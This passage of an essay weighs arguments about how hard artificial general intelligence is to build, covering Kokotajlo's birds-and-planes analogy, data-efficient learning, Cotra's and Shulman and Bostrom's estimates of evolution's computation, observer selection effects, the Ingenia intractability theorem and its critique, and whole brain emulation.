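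Brette also thinks the brain doesn't program itself. Its connections change with experience, but only according to certain biological processes, and a cat can't rewire itself to play chess.

Brette traces the mistake partly to a 1943 result by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who showed that networks of very simple model neurons can carry out any logical function. For example, a neuron with two inputs computes "A and B" if it fires only when both are active. If the modeller lowers the threshold to one active input, it computes "A or B". But the modeller makes that change from outside the network, he points out. A heap of transistors could also compute anything if someone wired it up suitably, but that doesn't make the heap a computer. In a brain, the strengths of the connections keep changing as part of the brain's own activity, without anybody adjusting them between runs.

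If Brette is right, the brain has no program for engineers to find and translate into a computer language, which rules out one shortcut to AGI. But his argument doesn't show that a programmable machine can't do what a brain does. An artificial network has the adjustable settings that he says brains lack, and training adjusts them towards a goal that engineers choose.

The strongest case for difficulty, which doesn't depend on any one of these writers, is that evolution produced many interdependent parts, as Yudkowsky stressed, and left no plan that explains them. Scientists may take a very long time to work out what those parts do. If general intelligence needs most of them, engineers will have to wait for that research or somehow discover the same things themselves.

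### What birds can tell us about brains

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, criticized this whole family of arguments in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). He imagines the same debate twice, about AI in 2021 and about flying machines in the late 1800s, between "Shorty", who expects the machine soon, and "Longs", who expects a long wait.

| | Flying machines | AI |
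|---|---|---|
| Shorty's example from nature | Birds | Brains |
| What Shorty thinks matters most | An engine's power and weight | A network's size and training time |
| Shorty's milestone | An engine with as much power per kilogram as bird muscle | A network as big as a human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime |
| Longs's objection | Nobody knows how birds soar without flapping, or how they steer | Nobody knows how brains learn from so little data |

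In both debates, Shorty admits that engineers will have many details to work out after the milestone, but expects this to take only a few years. Longs replies that evolution needed billions of generations to get those details right.

Shorty was right about flight. Kokotajlo guessed that low power per kilogram had held back flying machines, and his research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected figures for engines from the period to check. Engines' power per kilogram rose over the years, and the first aeroplanes flew at around the time it reached that of bird muscle. The Wright brothers' 1903 engine produced about 12 horsepower and weighed about 80 kilograms, or roughly 110 watts per kilogram. According to Kokotajlo, human muscle produces only about a tenth as much power per kilogram as bird muscle, so people had little hope of flapping or pedalling into the air before then.

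The data are patchy. Nanjajjar couldn't find the power or weight of many early engines. Most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, so Kokotajlo guesses that the engines themselves were about twice as good as the graph shows. The figure for birds comes from a single species. Kokotajlo argues that these problems don't change the overall picture, and he is probably right, because errors of that size are small compared with the improvement in engines over the century.

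Kokotajlo draws a bolder conclusion from the graph, that insight and experiment decided who invented the aeroplane but not in which decade. In 1903, the American astronomer Samuel Langley had an engine with about 52 horsepower and several times as much power per kilogram as the Wrights' engine, but his aircraft fell into the Potomac twice. The Wrights succeeded because they had worked out how to control an aircraft. This fits Kokotajlo's conclusion, since someone else would probably have solved control within a few years. But Langley's failure also shows that a powerful enough engine doesn't by itself produce a machine that works.

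Kokotajlo's larger claim is that more power makes a design problem easier. He writes that with engines 100 times better, even a crude craft would fly, such as a U-shaped one with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity to keep it steady. He later admitted that a low centre of gravity wouldn't keep it steady. This mistake doesn't refute him, since a powerful enough craft could stay upright some other way, but here too extra power didn't solve the problem of control.

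### Why an intricate brain is weak evidence

Kokotajlo argues that even if AGI required only a simple network ten times the size of the human brain, "my brain would still look the way it does", because evolution would have favored intricacy anyway.

A brain ten times as large would need too much food and be too big to be born, so natural selection favours any trick that gets the same ability from a smaller one. Learning for ten times as long would mean a childhood ten times as long, with more chances to be eaten, so it helps to inherit some behaviour ready-made. Such tricks are also easy for evolution to find, because it tests millions of animals in every generation anyway. And an animal with a very capable brain but no instincts might not reproduce. Kokotajlo suspects that much of the brain's complexity keeps people pursuing what evolution selected for and does little to make them clever.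 The specific inborn rewards that dopamine learning depends on fit this idea well.

A small calculation shows how much the argument weakens the complexity brake. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that a simple, large design would be enough for AGI. You also think evolution would produce an intricate brain 90 percent of the time if such a design were enough, and always if it weren't. Learning that the brain is intricate should then raise the chance that a simple design isn't enough from 50 percent to 1 / (1 + 0.9), or about 53 percent. That increase is far too small to show that AGI is hard to build.

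Kokotajlo argues that someone who thinks AGI is far off because brains have some feature must show both that AGI probably requires the feature and that engineers won't get it fairly soon after they have large enough networks and enough training. Planes fly without most of what birds have. They use far more energy, can't flap and need runways. Planes did need a way to control their flight, but engineers solved that quickly.

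But flight is only one case, and people remember it because it worked. The sun shows that nuclear fusion can release energy, yet after about 70 years engineers still have no fusion power station. Kokotajlo calls his own example weak evidence and would like to see a study of many inventions that had an obvious counterpart in nature. Flight also has an unusually clear test of success, whereas a system can do very well at some intellectual tasks and very badly at others, so it is harder to say which measurements matter or when a network has caught up with a brain.

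### Learning from little data

Kokotajlo tries out his two tests on the brain's ability to learn from far less data than AI systems do. A child encounters about 100 million words by the age of 13. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, uses that figure as its upper limit. Llama 3 was trained on about 11 trillion words, or about 110,000 times as many.

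The gap proves little by itself. Kokotajlo notes that a bird that used energy as wastefully as a plane would soon starve, yet planes work well because people can buy fuel. Likewise, engineers can collect trillions of words, far more than a child could.

He therefore wrote a better version of his opponents' argument. In this version, an AI that only does jobs with plenty of data, such as answering calls or driving trucks, won't transform the world. Managing a company, leading an army or designing a new kind of chip provides few examples to learn from, and mistakes have serious consequences. By the time an AI that learned slowly had gathered enough experience, the job would have changed. Kokotajlo thought this was a good argument but wasn't convinced by it, partly because he had made up its factual claims to show what a sound argument would look like.

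AGI does need to learn some new jobs quickly, but it doesn't have to learn everything from little data. A model can train once on trillions of words and then learn a new task from a few examples. Evolution gives a child a head start too. The important comparison is how quickly each learns something new after that preparation.

On this measure, the gap has narrowed quickly in some settings. The best models worked out ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games far more efficiently in September 2026 than in March, though practice with similar games may explain some of the improvement. AI looks much weaker on other tasks. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed at open-ended research, where there are few examples of success to learn from. A model with fixed weights also can't build lasting skill over months the way a new employee does.

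Kokotajlo's imaginary opponent also had to show that efficient learning was hard to achieve. The opponent said that engineers had tried for decades and that bigger networks wouldn't improve efficiency enough. Within the year, a program called EfficientZero made this argument less persuasive by reaching typical human scores on a set of Atari games after two hours of play on each.

Two results from 2025 support the same conclusion. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford trained language models on just 200 million tokens of text, with no limit on computation. They estimated that penalising large weights much more heavily and combining the predictions of several models could match the usual method with about a fifth of the data. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, trained a tiny network of 7 million weights on about 1,000 visual puzzles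 and many altered copies of them. It scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1, an older puzzle test on which much larger models had done poorly, although it can only do puzzles of that kind.

Neither result comes close to a child's efficiency with language. Closing the 110,000-fold gap would take about seven improvements as large as the Stanford one, multiplied together. But engineers may not have to close the whole gap, since a model has to be trained on its trillions of words only once.

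AGI needs to learn from little data only in the limited sense that it must be able to learn new jobs from few examples. It remains open whether this ability is hard to build. A sceptic has a better case with lasting learning on the job than with the number of words a model is trained on, because more text doesn't obviously provide that kind of learning.

### How much computation did evolution do?

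If engineers can't design the missing parts, they could in principle search for them as evolution did. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation this might take as part of a long report on when AI might transform the world. She counted only the activity of nervous systems, starting with the first animals that had neurons, about a billion years ago. She assumed about 10^21 animals alive at a time. Most would be tiny creatures comparable to today's roundworms, whose nervous systems she credited with about 10^4 operations per second each. Together they would perform

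10^21 × 10^4 = 10^25 operations per second

A billion years is about 3 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16, so the total is

10^25 × 10^16 = 10^41 operations

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Cotra's total is 200 trillion times as large. In her forecast, she gave only 10 percent weight to the possibility that AI would need a search this large.

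An earlier calculation, in Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), produced higher numbers. They start from the world's 10^19 insects. If each has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, that makes 10^24 insect neurons, which they multiply by ten to include all other animals. They ask how fast a computer would have to be to simulate a billion years of activity in 10^25 neurons within one year. The answer depends heavily on how detailed the simulation of each neuron is.

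| Model of a neuron | Operations per second for one neuron | Speed needed to repeat evolution in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of whole groups of neurons | About 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Neuron with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | About 10^40 |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | About 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

(Shulman and Bostrom put the bottom of the range at 10^31, which is about a thousand times too low on their own figures.)

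The fastest supercomputer when they wrote could perform 10^16 operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. After a century at that rate, the best machine would reach about 10^31 operations per second. So repeating evolution by brute force will not be feasible for a very long time.

Engineers don't need to repeat most of what evolution did. Computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to recreate the chemistry that powers a cell. Much of evolution also went into things that have little to do with intelligence, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. It kept producing the same fatal mutations. Even when intelligence helped an animal, the benefit might not outweigh the drawbacks of a longer childhood or a brain that needed more energy. Engineers could select for intelligence directly, using tests that get gradually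 harder, and avoid the local optima that trap a species.

Shulman and Bostrom say these savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they know no good way to tell which. This uncertainty makes the estimate almost useless as a forecast. Saving 5 orders of magnitude would reduce Cotra's total to 10^36 operations, which is still far out of reach, while saving 25 would reduce it to 10^16, which a laptop could finish in a day.

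Engineers also face a problem that evolution didn't, because they would have to simulate a physically realistic world or use slow, breakable robots. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that intelligence needs a very realistic world, and AlphaZero and language models suggest that a lot of ability can develop without one. Gradient descent also makes better use of each step than natural selection does. Cotra's total is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on the amount of search that engineers might need, and that limit holds only if evolution on Earth wasn't unusually lucky.

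### Intelligent observers and lucky planets

Shulman and Bostrom point out a flaw in the common argument that AGI can't be very hard to build because blind evolution produced intelligence. Whether intelligence evolves on nearly every planet with life or on only one such planet in 10^1000, everyone who wonders about the matter lives on a planet where it did evolve. Because of this observer selection effect, we seemingly can't infer from our own existence which case we are in.

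Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and the disagreement matters a great deal. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a coin toss. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You wake up in one of the rooms and don't yet know its number.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from all the people who exist. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. You then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, which was certain if the coin landed heads but had only a 1 percent chance if it landed tails. The probability of heads is now 1 / (1 + 0.01), or about 99 percent.

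Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that many people exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people as heads, so you start out thinking tails is 100 times as likely. Learning that your room is one of the first ten exactly cancels this, so you end up at 50 percent.

The self-indication assumption heavily favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would be far more observers like us if it did. Even if the rest of the evidence made the view that intelligence is hard to evolve a trillion trillion times as likely as the alternative, someone who accepts the assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hard view is false. Shulman and Bostrom accept that some people will find this absurd. The same reasoning would make us certain that the universe contains infinitely many people like us, as long as we gave the idea any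 chance of being true.

Without that assumption, we need evidence that the selection effect doesn't bias. Every observer must find that its own ancestors evolved intelligence, but nothing guarantees that other animals on its planet did too. Octopuses, crows and elephants all became fairly clever after their lineages separated from ours, so those abilities probably didn't take extreme luck to evolve.

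Shulman describes the three possibilities this leaves in a set of slides. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a simple worm. The step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human may be the improbable one. Or the wormlike ancestor of all these animals may by great luck have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. Eyes show how this last possibility could work. They evolved many times in very different forms, but all use the same family of light-sensitive proteins, which the common ancestor of the animals that have them already had.

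The absence of a second species with human-level intelligence on Earth is weak evidence that the last step to that level is hard. The first species to reach it tends to take over the planet, and humans may have driven their closest rivals to extinction.

The selection effect weakens the case for Cotra's ceiling. If Earth was one lucky planet among many, a fair estimate of the search's size would have to include all the planets where evolution failed. But the selection effect matters much less to engineers who don't search blindly. If the improbable event was the first living cell or the first neuron, nobody building an AI has to wait for it to happen again. People can study brains and train machines on what people have written, and neither becomes harder because brains were unlikely to evolve.

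### An attempt to prove that AGI is out of reach

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, and five colleagues claim to have settled this question mathematically, at least for systems that learn from examples of human behaviour. Their Ingenia theorem is named after an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia. They ask whether she could build such a system even under highly idealised conditions.

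Her data consist of situations paired with what a person did in each one. She has to find a computer program, no longer than some limit K, that behaves acceptably in new situations. For a situation s, let Bₛ be the set of acceptable behaviours and B the set of all possible ones. The program A passes if

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε

The fraction on the right is the chance of behaving acceptably by picking at random. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are acceptable, random choice succeeds 1 percent of the time. The program has to beat random choice by a margin of ε, which can be tiny, so succeeding 1.1 percent of the time might be enough. The margin can also shrink as descriptions of situations get longer, but not too fast. Dr. Ingenia's method doesn't have to work every time, either. According to the theorem, the problem is intractable even by these low standards.

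A problem is intractable if every method of solving it takes time that grows explosively with the problem's size. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, but one that takes 2^n steps would need about 40 trillion years on a computer doing a billion steps a second.

The proof uses a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. In 2022, Shuichi Hirahara showed that this problem is intractable if certain famously hard problems have no fast solution, as most computer scientists assume. You are given strings of 0s and 1s, each labeled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and you have to say which is true.

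Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that worked on any data. You could give it the strings and labels, then test the program it returned on fresh examples. If a perfect program existed, the returned program would beat chance often enough. If none existed, it would fail the test. Her method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out, so no such method exists.

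The reasoning is sound for a method that works on any data, but Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that Dr. Ingenia doesn't need such a method. Her data describe people, and human behaviour is highly structured. A person playing chess mostly makes legal moves, and photographs of the world look nothing like random dots. The original article introduces the data as human behaviour, but its proof allows any data that a computer can generate quickly. Even if no method can learn every pattern in that larger set, one might still learn the patterns in human behaviour.

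Guerzhoy shows that every step of the proof stays the same if human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. If the proof worked, it would therefore also show that no machine can learn to label those photographs, which machines have done well since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

One way to rescue the theorem would be to show that human behaviour is almost as varied as arbitrary data, since people can follow nearly any written procedure. Guerzhoy replies that people can't carry out very long procedures in their heads, and that if they use pen and paper, the intermediate steps can go into the data and make learning easier. The task may become impossible if the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a coded message, but that kind of impossibility is uninteresting because it comes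 from missing information.

Inductive bias is another obstacle to a repair. No method works on all data, but a learner whose assumptions suit human behaviour might still succeed. A summary in Neerlandistiek (2024) of a talk by van Rooij includes a similar qualification, that the result holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose an architecture.

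For the same reason, Guerzhoy rejects the claim that the theorem reliably sets a minimum difficulty for AGI. Van Rooij and colleagues made Dr. Ingenia's job easier by idealising her conditions, but they also made it harder by demanding a method that works on any data, and they haven't shown that the first change outweighs the second. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like behaviour is learnable. Such behaviour could contain patterns that no practical learner can find, but someone would have to identify them.

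### Copying a brain cell by cell

An engineer who can't understand the brain or train a substitute might try to copy one. In this approach, called whole brain emulation, researchers would scan a brain in enough detail to record its cells and connections, then simulate them on a computer. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) disputed Paul Allen's view, arguing that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand.

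Allen and Greaves had anticipated this with their own bird example. According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they thought a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because you would also have to know how the parts work together. A brain scan is likewise static, so simulating the brain also requires rules for how each kind of cell behaves.

Research on the roundworm *C. elegans* supports them. Researchers published a nearly complete map of its 302 neurons in 1986, and no simulation yet reproduces everything the worm can do. The map shows which neurons connect, but it contains little information about how strong each connection is, how it changes, or how chemicals drifting between cells affect it. Brette's point applies strongly here. A brain's connections keep changing as it works, so a copy without the rules for those changes might briefly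 act like the original but couldn't learn.

A more encouraging result came in 2024, when Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated a fruit fly's brain, which has well over 100,000 neurons, using a map of its connections and the same very simple rule for every neuron. The simulation correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to sugar and make the fly start to feed. So a wiring map can reveal a good deal about some behaviour even when the model of each neuron is crude, though this doesn't show that the simulation could reproduce the full range of a fly's behaviour.

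Computing power may not be the biggest obstacle. By Shulman and Bostrom's figures, simulating 86 billion very simple neurons takes about 10^14 operations per second, and simulating neurons with realistic electrical behaviour takes about 10^17. El Capitan, a supercomputer that opened in California in 2024, performs almost 2 × 10^18. Simulating neurons with many compartments would take between about 60 and 600 such machines. These figures ignore the work of moving signals between processors, which could be considerable.

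Scanning is further behind. Also in 2024, a team from Harvard and Google published a map of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex. The tissue contained about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, and the data took up 1.4 million gigabytes. A whole brain is about 1.2 million times as large, so its scan would fill roughly 1.7 trillion gigabytes.

The complexity brake is therefore a much better argument against copying a brain than against building AGI another way. Someone who copies a brain doesn't need a theory of thought, but has to reproduce its cells accurately, and may not know which details matter until the copy fails. An engineer who trains a network can ignore any detail of the brain that doesn't help.

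A successful copy would also inherit all of the brain's evolutionary leftovers. It would get thirsty despite having no body, confuse old passwords with new ones, and have a blind spot. Its owners might want to remove these traits, but they would first need to know what else depended on them, and copying was supposed to make that understanding unnecessary. But a faithful copy would also have roughly the same abilities as the person it came from, across all kinds of tasks. Shulman and Bostrom expect that only a close emulation would match human abilities so evenly, since other software is already far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.
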